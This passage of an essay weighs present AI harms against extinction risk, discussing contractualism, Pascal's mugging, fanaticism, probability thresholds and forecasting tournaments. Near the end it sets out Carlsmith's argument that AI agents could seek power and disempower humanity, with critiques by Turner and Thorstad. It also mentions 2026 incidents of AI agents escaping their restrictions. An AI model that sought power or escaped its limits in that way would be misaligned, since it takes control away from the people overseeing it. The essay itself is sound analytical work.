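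Ex post contractualists, who care about the people who end up dead, would fund the research if each citizen faced a separate risk, because the donation would then almost certainly save someone, and probably about 50 people. But an AI disaster would kill either everyone in the country or no one. Curran argues that the philanthropist therefore cannot tell the patients that treating them would lead to 50 deaths, because there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Instead, each of the 100 million citizens would have a complaint of death, discounted by the tiny chance that the research makes a difference.

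Partially aggregative views could still favour the research if those discounted complaints were relevant to the patients' claims. To test this, Curran asks whether someone could refuse to save another person to avoid the smaller harm themselves. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but most people would say he must cross. Curran argues that if Harry cannot cite that risk as a reason to leave one child to die, the citizens cannot cite an even smaller risk against the ten patients' claims.

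Some philosophers think ex post contractualists should treat cases with the same expected loss alike, a principle Zameska discusses. It would then not matter whether 50 expected deaths came from separate accidents or from one possible disaster. Curran replies that an expected number matters only when people can use it to predict roughly what will happen.

The argument may count against contractualism as much as against spending on catastrophic risks. Curran notes that the same reasoning would rule out many existing precautions against natural disasters, and suggests that any moral theory that requires delaying a trainload of passengers to save one person's life may also rule out work on catastrophic risk.

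*If contractualism, then AMF*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, reaches a similar conclusion from the ex ante version. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. In the paper's example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Eliminating the risk to the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, while eliminating Amy's would prevent half of one, but her claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs. By the same reasoning, a donor should help people who face a large and preventable risk before slightly lowering everyone's risk of extinction.

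Bed nets fit the example less neatly than Amy does, because a charity gives them to whole districts and cannot tell which children would otherwise have died. Suppose protecting one child costs $7. GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs $7,000, so the charity would protect 1,000 children for each life it saved, and each child's risk of death would fall by 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the reduction each person would get from Programme B, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. A programme that lowered it from 10% to 9% would give every living person a reduction of 1 in 100, ten times what the net gives a child. Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would take priority if the risk and the possible reduction were large enough, but doubts that most people's estimates are that high. It thinks future people add little to the case for that work, since any particular one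 of them is extremely unlikely ever to exist.

A contractualist's verdict can also depend on whether programmes are compared one pair at a time or all together. Suppose a government is choosing between 100 measures like Programme B and 100 health programmes, each of which lowers the risk of death in a different town by 1 in 1,000. A contractualist who compares them in pairs will choose the health programme every time, because someone in the town gains ten times as much as anyone gains from the catastrophe measure. Yet the 100 catastrophe measures together would lower everyone's risk by 1 in 100, so every resident would be better off with that package. A contractualist can avoid this result by assessing whole budgets, but can then no longer reject a single programme just because it reduces each person's risk only slightly.

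### Identified patients and anonymous deaths

Programme A is certain to prevent 1,000 deaths this year. How much each person gains from it depends on how many people share the risk it removes. Programme B would reduce the risk to everyone on Earth by the same amount, 1 in 10,000.

| Who might die without Programme A | Each person's gain from A | Each person's gain from B | Stronger individual claim |
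|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 identified patients | Almost 1 in 1 | 1 in 10,000 | A |
| A town of 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | A |
| A city of 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
| Everyone on Earth | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 | B |

If the 1,000 are patients on a list, an ex ante contractualist chooses Programme A, although Programme B prevents 800 times as many expected deaths. If the same number of deaths is spread over the whole world, each person gains 800 times as much from Programme B, so the contractualist chooses B instead. In the city case, the individual claims are equally strong, but far more people have one under Programme B, which would break the tie in its favour.

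The deaths in every row would happen this year, but the rows differ in how precisely anyone can say who will die. Victims can also be identified long before a harm occurs. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to destroy a particular village in 2050, its residents would already have claims as strong as the patients'. On the ex ante view, then, present victims have special priority only where someone can identify them or narrow them down to a fairly small group.

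Ex post contractualists would choose Programme A in all four rows, because 1,000 people will certainly die without it, even if the deaths are spread across the world, while Programme B has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving anyone. This gives the unknown victims of polluted air a strong claim, which ex ante contractualism often cannot do. But 1,000 predictable deaths in 2090 would justify equally strong complaints, so again the strength of the claim does not depend on the harm happening now. The same reasoning commits ex post contractualists to choosing the vaccine that paralyses a million legs.

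### How many present harms have identified victims

Hospitals help identified people, and so do courts when they free a wrongly convicted prisoner. But most regulation protects people nobody can name, as when officials limit exhaust fumes, inspect restaurant kitchens or redesign a dangerous junction. The value of a statistical life is meant for such decisions.

Public health officials have long had to choose between saving the greatest number of people and saving those most at risk. John (2014) describes this conflict, named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. A small reduction in everyone's blood pressure, for example, might prevent more heart attacks than intensive treatment of the few patients with the highest readings. John finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases but probably not all.

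The victims of many harms attributed to AI can be identified only after the harm occurs. If a bank's credit model discriminates by caste, investigators can find the people it has already turned down. But a rule that makes the bank fix the model will mostly help future applicants, whom nobody can identify yet. The past victims have a strong claim to have their applications reconsidered, but that claim doesn't make preventing future refusals a higher priority than preventing other harms to unknown people.

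New information can also turn a statistical victim into an identified one. Suppose a vaccine will fail in 1,000 of a million children because of a gene they carry. Frick would reject the vaccine if officials knew which children carry the gene, but could accept it if finding out would be extremely expensive. Rüger imagines that officials have tested every child and then lost the names. On Frick's view the vaccine would now be permissible, though the same children would die. A government that followed this rule could sometimes justify a policy more easily by not learning whom the policy would fail.

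### Wrongs with someone responsible

Critics of AI companies often put present harms first for a different reason. When a biased system refuses someone a loan, that person has been wronged, and the company that built or used the system is responsible. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) develop this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to calculations in which preventing extinction outweighs everything else. In their view, human rights protect dignity and autonomy, and benefits to others cannot simply outweigh a violation of those rights.

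They also argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies, which will keep making profits if AI stays under control and will have no use for them if it kills everyone. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and appear responsible without answering for the harm its products do now. This argument is less convincing for regulation than for research, because the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have cost AI companies money immediately.

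Speculative risks can also have a responsible party. If a company recklessly builds a system that might kill everyone, it wrongs the people it endangers even if the disaster never comes. Malaria is a present harm, but no company inflicts it. Giving priority to wrongs would therefore mean putting reckless AI development and biased lending ahead of malaria and asteroids.

It is also unclear whether righting a wrong should take priority over preventing a greater misfortune. Rethink Priorities describes a man, Bill, who has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window. He can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonizing death. Bill owes Ann the repair, but he should save Carl. The example shows only that claims of justice do not automatically take priority, because a broken window is trivial and a serious injustice would be much harder to set aside.

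Bill still owes Ann the repair afterwards, which suggests that responsibility has more to do with the remedy than with how much a harm counts. Courts can make a lender compensate the applicants it refused, and a regulator can ban the system and fine the company. This takes staff and time but need not take money from a pandemic programme. Nobody is liable for an asteroid strike, so protection against asteroids has to be publicly funded. Compensation for extinction would come too late even if a company were to blame, so a government would have to rely on safety rules, licences or penalties for creating the risk.

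Someone can be owed compensation without having had a strong claim to prevention. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why people injured by useful but risky practices should be compensated. Allowing people to drive may have been in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of a pedestrian who was later hit, but most people would still think the pedestrian deserved compensation.

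Responsibility matters more directly when the government itself commits the wrong. Suppose a welfare office uses software that wrongly cuts off disabled people's benefits. The office could not justify keeping the software by spending the savings on biosecurity, because it has no right to that money. Loi and colleagues' claim about rights is strongest here. It limits what a government may do to people to prevent a catastrophe, but it does not settle whether the next available dollar should go towards stopping private discrimination or preventing a pandemic.

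### Harms to disadvantaged people

The other argument from justice is about who suffers. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues warn that talk of annihilation makes algorithmic bias, misinformation and lost privacy look trivial. They argue that the pursuit of profit can hide racial discrimination and the exploitation of workers, which add to the threats disadvantaged communities already face. They want "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and an ethics that first ensures people living now can lead minimally good lives.

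Officials could act on this by giving more weight to harms to people who are already badly off. Suppose everyone whom Programme A would save belongs to the poorest tenth of humanity. Extinction would kill everyone, so a tenth of the 800,000 expected deaths that Programme B prevents, or 80,000, are also in that group. Programme B still ranks higher, however much extra weight officials give to the poorest.

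The extra weight can change the result when the totals are closer. If Programme B lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 4 million, it would prevent 2,000 expected deaths, 200 of them among the poorest tenth. Programme A would then be better if officials gave each death in that group more than 2.25 times the usual weight. This justifies giving some present harms more weight than their size alone would suggest, but the same reasoning applies to any catastrophe that would hit the poor hardest. Officials can include these weights in a direct comparison without treating speculative risks as a separate category.

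Discrimination is harder to address by adjusting a cost-benefit calculation, because it is not just a matter of how many people die or how poor they are. Jecker and colleagues want governments to work with the communities that AI harms and to address the power of the largest technology companies, and giving those harms more weight in the calculation would not achieve either.

Concern for the worst-off also does not always favour addressing the AI harms that wealthy countries discuss most. Rethink Priorities doubts that contractualists could justify helping homeless people in a rich country before far poorer people abroad, even if fellow citizens have some special claim. A government that put the most disadvantaged first might fund fighting malaria before reducing algorithmic bias or extinction risk.

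## Whether very small probabilities should be ignored

When officials compare dangers by expected harm, a large enough loss can outweigh any present harm, however unlikely the loss is. Someone willing to compare a 1% risk of extinction with deaths from polluted air may balk at a risk of one in a quadrillion. Some philosophers conclude that people should ignore such small probabilities.

### Pascal's mugging

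Yudkowsky named the best-known example, Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger, who has no weapon, asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise, however generous. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

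Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Pascal could instead lower the probability as the promise grows. He does this earlier in the dialogue, when he puts the chance that the mugger will repay ten times the money at 1 in 1,000, but thinks repayment of 2,000 times is much less likely because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the prize rises, a bigger promise never makes the deal better.

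That defence works less well when the size of the prize does not depend on a stranger's word. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will kill everyone, and that a brewery that also makes vaccines will lose the electricity for its laboratory unless somebody buys one more pint. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation.

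The stranger adds that every choice carries some risk of this kind. Driving to one supermarket instead of another might cause a collision with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that people can invent such stories about both supermarkets, so the risks cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference, multiplied by ten quadrillion lives, could outweigh the ordinary reasons for choosing a supermarket.

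The pint is a bargain only because the calculation includes future generations. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the pint saves about eight millionths of a life, and a programme has to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8 million to match the 1,000 deaths that Programme A prevents. An official who compares dangers directly and counts only living people is therefore safe from both muggers.

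### Fifty thousand trades

*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good can outweigh any sure good. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a matching definition for losses, which is closer to the choice governments face. A fanatic about losses would accept any certain loss, such as a million deaths this year, to avoid a minute chance of a large enough catastrophe.

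*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, even though it is easy to reject when stated so baldly. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. You accept, and he offers another exchange, again for ten times as many years and a 0.1% lower chance of success.

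| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in a billion trillion |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so each looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you are almost certain to die that night.

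There are three ways to respond. You can accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and say that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid and refuse one of the trades, even though it offers a vastly larger payoff at a slightly lower probability. Or you can deny that betterness is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Someone with those preferences might pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the original ticket back.

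Timidity may seem the obvious choice when the good at stake is a longer life, because extra years may eventually add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a similar limit harder to believe for saving other people's lives. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify it so that, if it switches on, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is plainly an improvement. The engineer then offers to multiply the larger number by ten again, with one fewer person saved in the 1% case.

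After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves nobody in the 1% case and an astronomical number of people otherwise. Its chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A person who is timid about that drop has to say that the final machine is no better than the original, even though each modification improved it.

### The argument from the Indus Valley

Wilkinson offers several arguments for accepting fanaticism and considers the last of them the most compelling. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and thinks that a one in a billion chance of saving lives, however many, is no better than saving one life for certain. The argument then runs as follows:

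1. How good the world is overall depends partly on the past, including how well people lived in the Indus Valley during the Bronze Age. Nobody can change that now, and archaeologists know little about it.
2. If this uncertainty is wide enough, one more life barely changes the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level. The long shot, with a big enough prize, raises that chance by at least as much at every level, and by more at some.
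3. An option that is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach some, is better. Economists call this principle *stochastic dominance*. The person must therefore prefer the long shot.
4. Now suppose archaeologists find out exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. That adds the same fixed amount to both options, so the person goes back to thinking that the long shot is no better.

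The person has to prefer the long shot today while knowing that anything they might discover would reverse that preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell replies that fanatics make the same kind of reversal. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, which saves two lives if it happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, so a fanatic who goes by expected value would prefer the unplayed game to any result it could have. A second, separate game has the same odds but saves one more life at every stage, so it must be better than the first. Yet once someone plays the second game, it will have saved a finite number of lives, and the fanatic will prefer the first game, which is still unplayed. The fanatic knows in advance that this will happen whatever the result.

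If such reversals are irrational, fanaticism is false, and if they are sometimes acceptable, the Indus Valley case no longer supports it. Russell doesn't claim to have refuted fanaticism and says that all the consistent views are "very strange".

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later rebuilt the argument on a weaker premise, that the ranking of two options should stay the same when someone adds distant events that neither option affects and that are statistically independent of both. Combined with stochastic dominance, this premise still implies fanaticism, apparently without Russell's contradiction. But the combination also implies almost every other verdict of expected value theory, so anyone who thinks some caution about ordinary gambles is reasonable has grounds to reject the premise.

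Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, which *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls permissivism. He holds that fanatical choices are permitted but not required. On this view, a government could decline a long shot without making a mistake, but it couldn't call another government irrational for taking it.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

Another response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later put the threshold at 1 in 10,000. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains that Buffon chose this number because a 56-year-old man had about that chance of dying on any given day, and reasonable people ignored it. Condorcet used similar reasoning to arrive at 1 in 144,768. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton suggests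 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's. Under Monton's threshold, we would still have to consider the story told by Balfour's stranger, which has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, but we could ignore Bostrom's mugger. Buffon's method, which uses the chance of dying on a given day, also gives different thresholds for different people. A 40-year-old American now has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of dying on a given day, which would make the threshold 19 times lower. Daily risks also accumulate, so a man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying every day for a year has ignored a 3.6% risk of dying that year.

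Monton defends ignoring probabilities below some threshold because people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson answers that so many people make moral decisions that their gains and losses average out across the world. This holds for road improvements, which governments make by the thousand, but it is less convincing for extinction, which can happen only once.

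The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any workable rule must let them treat "almost zero" as zero. Wilkinson objects that the threshold for ignoring probabilities would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000, they may also ignore one slightly above it, and then one slightly above that, until they may ignore every probability.

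The result also depends on how people divide up events. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that is clearly worth playing, although each outcome is too improbable to count. Kosonen applies the problem to pandemics. The chance that one destroys humanity between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is tiny, as is the chance for every other hour. Even a 1% risk over ten years is only about 1 in 9 million per hour, so an official who assessed each hour separately and ignored chances that small would ignore the entire risk.

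*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests fixing this by grouping neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold, but somebody still has to decide how large the groups should be. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises a problem that grouping does not solve. Once a possibility falls below the threshold, people stop caring how bad it is. With Buffon's threshold, they would be indifferent between a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing ten people and the same risk of killing everyone.

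Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, *tail discounting*. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to the threshold, except to break ties. The hour of an extinction no longer matters, because all the extinctions sit together at the bottom of the ranking. Kosonen mainly objects that traders could exploit someone who followed this rule by getting them to pay for something they could have kept for free.

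### Programme B at the threshold

Programme B lowers the chance of extinction over ten years from 1% to 0.99%. The 1% risk is 100 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the reduction of 0.01 percentage points is exactly equal to the threshold.

| Probability that officials compare with the threshold | Size | Expected deaths that Programme B prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 1 in 100 | 800,000 |
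| The programme prevents extinction within ten years | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000, or none if the rule also excludes probabilities exactly at the threshold |
| The programme prevents extinction in a particular year | About 1 in 100,000 | None |

The danger and the programme are the same in every row. If a ministry split Programme B into two projects, each lowering the risk by 1 in 20,000, it could reject both as worthless while approving the combined programme.

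The answer is clearer under tail discounting. If officials ignore the worst 1 in 10,000 of the possibilities, the remaining chance of extinction is about 0.99% without Programme B and 0.98% with it. The difference is the same as before, so the programme keeps essentially all its value.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. She rejects the claim that catastrophic risks are too small to matter, because common estimates for this century are far above any sensible threshold for ignoring them. She gives more weight to the claim that each person's chance of making a difference is too small, because one person's donation or career may well have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

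### Votes, seat belts and asteroids

People routinely act on very small probabilities. The average American has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a car crash each year. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, that is 1 in 10 million per trip, yet few people would call it irrational to fasten a seat belt. Similarly, suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would prevent 10,000 deaths. In expectation, the vote prevents a thousandth of a death, which is worth $10,000 at the usual value of a statistical life.

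Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject projects for the long-term future on the grounds that their chances of success are small without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* likewise compares work on existential risks to voting.

Much safety regulation lowers any one person's risk only slightly, so it would fail a probability threshold applied to each person separately. Kosonen notes in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that discounting person by person can give a different answer from discounting for the whole population.

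Her asteroid example shows how the same mistake could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and 50,000 crews each have one missile with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, the chance of success is about 92%. If each crew ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, none will fire.

The natural solution is for each crew to consider what all the crews can achieve together. Kosonen argues that people working to prevent existential catastrophes can reason the same way, and that together they have a considerable chance of making a difference. This reasoning does not justify paying the mugger. If all 8 billion people alive each paid a different mugger, and each promise had an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being kept, the chance that any mugger kept a promise would be less than one in a million.

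Road safety differs from Programme B in that seat belts save a predictable number of lives every year, whereas all the world's work on extinction risk might turn out to have prevented nothing. An election is a closer comparison, since all the votes for one side may turn out to make no difference. But pollsters can estimate how close an election will be, and nobody has a comparable way to estimate the risk of extinction.

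### Whether the disputed risks are that small

Many proposals for reducing catastrophic risk do not depend on very small probabilities. Shulman and Thornley assume that their full package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. The $20 billion for nuclear weapons and AI would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by 1 in 32,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. Bostrom's argument about 10 quadrillion future lives is much more vulnerable to the objection that small probabilities should be ignored, because it involves a risk reduction of only 1 in 100 million.

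*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that the risk from AI is too large to dismiss in this way. It says that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Something with a 1% chance of happening within a decade is a credible near-term risk and deserves precautions. The chance of extinction is lower than the chance that superintelligence arrives, but if superintelligence had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk would still be 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

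A commenter on the post argues that 1% is too high because superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades. The commenter thinks the chance for any particular decade should start far below 1% and sees little evidence for raising it. The post's author replies that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade of rapid AI progress than in an average one. Another participant starts from a 25% chance over the next century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and even a fifth of that would be 0.5%.

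The first commenter also doubts that anyone can reduce the risk, because researchers cannot study a technology that doesn't exist. This objection is about how much a programme could reduce the risk, not how large the risk is. It is weaker now that the incidents of 2026 have given researchers real cases of AI agents escaping their restrictions.

A threshold cannot settle the disagreement about the 1%. One critic compares a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 2% chance within ten years with another who gives it 0.002%. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the first must take the possibility seriously and the second may ignore it. If no such system appears in that time, both can still say their forecasts were reasonable.

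## What to do when the probability cannot be estimated

Officials comparing Programme A with Programme B need to know only whether the probability of extinction is above or below the level at which the two programmes prevent the same number of deaths. Critics of AI forecasts doubt that anyone can estimate the probability well enough to tell.

### Where the two programmes break even

Programme B removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction over ten years. If that risk is p and 8 billion people are alive, the number of expected deaths it prevents is:

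8 billion × p × 1/100 = 80 million × p

Programme A prevents 1,000 deaths, so the two programmes prevent the same number of expected deaths when p is 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125%. An official who believes that the risk is somewhere between 0.01% and 10% can still choose Programme B, because the whole range is above that threshold, even though its ends differ by a factor of 1,000. An official whose range runs from 1 in 10 million to 10% cannot choose on this basis, because Programme B would prevent 8 expected deaths at the bottom of the range and 8 million at the top.

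All this assumes that Programme B works. The more officials doubt that, the higher the risk has to be before the programme is worth funding.

| What officials believe about Programme B | Ten-year risk above which it beats Programme A |
|---|---|
| It certainly removes one hundredth of the risk | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10% chance that it removes one hundredth, otherwise no effect | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.1% chance that it removes one hundredth, otherwise no effect | 1 in 80 |
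| 55% chance that it removes one hundredth, 45% chance that it adds one hundredth | 1 in 8,000 |
| 45% chance that it removes one hundredth, 55% chance that it adds one hundredth | None |

With the 1% risk in the original example, Programme A is better in the third row as well as the last. In the last row, Programme B does more damage as the risk rises, so evidence that extinction is likely would count against funding Programme B.

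### Why astronomers can estimate a disaster nobody has seen

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted model or showing a good track record, but they think all three defences fail for AI extinction.

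Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these includes a case of people building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

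Catastrophic asteroid impacts have no direct precedent either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can measure how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Suppose impacts become eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. An impact 1,000 times as powerful as one that happens every century would then happen about once in 51,000 years. Researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The extrapolation is credible because the same physics applies to small and large rocks.

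AI forecasters have no such physics. Some estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a human brain, but this says nothing about whether people would lose control of it. The nearest thing to a theory of that is the argument that AI agents will seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version has six steps:

1. Companies can afford to build powerful AI agents.
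2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Agents with the intended goals are much harder to build than ones that only look safe.
4. Some of the flawed agents seek power over people.
5. They end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. That is an existential catastrophe.

If each step has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.07%, about 360 times lower.

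In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad examines the idea behind the third and fourth steps, that agents with very different goals might all pursue power because it helps with almost any goal. He replies that finding something useful is different from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI agents would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

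Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. In a simplified version of their model, an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose one of three other outcomes. If someone assigns four different values to the four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the highest value only a quarter of the time, so the agent prefers to keep running in the other three quarters of cases.

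Thorstad objects that counting the values an agent could have is a poor guide to which ones it will have. Someone who values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had these values the other way round, but a normal upbringing makes that very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more arrangements of values that favour a crime, without making this person any more likely to commit one. By the same counting argument, designers could confine an agent by offering it a closed region with many harmless activities, such as counting sheep, because most arrangements would favour entering the region and never leaving. If a clever agent would see through this trick, then counting outcomes does not predict how clever agents behave.

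Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which Thorstad takes as evidence that modern systems understand such limits. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act during a long task, as the break-ins of July 2026 suggest. Thorstad's objections remove one reason for a high estimate, but they do not show that the risk is below 1 in 80,000, since a catastrophe could happen even if nobody has a good argument that it will.

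### Forecasters F and G

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record gives officials little help in deciding whether to trust that judgement about rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

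F is the better forecaster, but their scores would hardly show it. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is 0.1%, G's forecast of 1% worsens the expected score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. F and G also follow different rules for only one event in a hundred, and luck on the others obscures the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that F would score better. A logarithmic scoring rule would still require about a hundred million.

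The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

The trillion overstates the difficulty because F and G answer different questions. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and around 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Testing them only on rare events would make it even easier. Suppose someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance when the true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. Officials could therefore detect exaggerated forecasts if they had a few hundred comparable events to check. They have no such set of events for AI catastrophes, so the objection rests on the missing reference class.

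### What forecasters have estimated

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks with 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because it takes so long to find out who was right.

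The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another and tried for months, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely the answers varied. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

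Spread evenly over the period, the experts' 3% is a risk of about 1 in 260 per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 2,000. Both are far above 1 in 80,000, so the eightfold gap between the medians does not affect the choice between A and B if Programme B works as described. The most sceptical forecasters would choose differently. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the middle 90% of the tournament's answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. At one in a million by 2100, even eliminating the risk for a decade would prevent slightly fewer than 1,000 expected deaths.

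Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have since been scored. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more, but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Across the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

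The people who did best on these questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so officials cannot use the results to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%. But the results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses such estimates should prefer the superforecasters'.

The institute asked a newer panel about AI catastrophes between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years:

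| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

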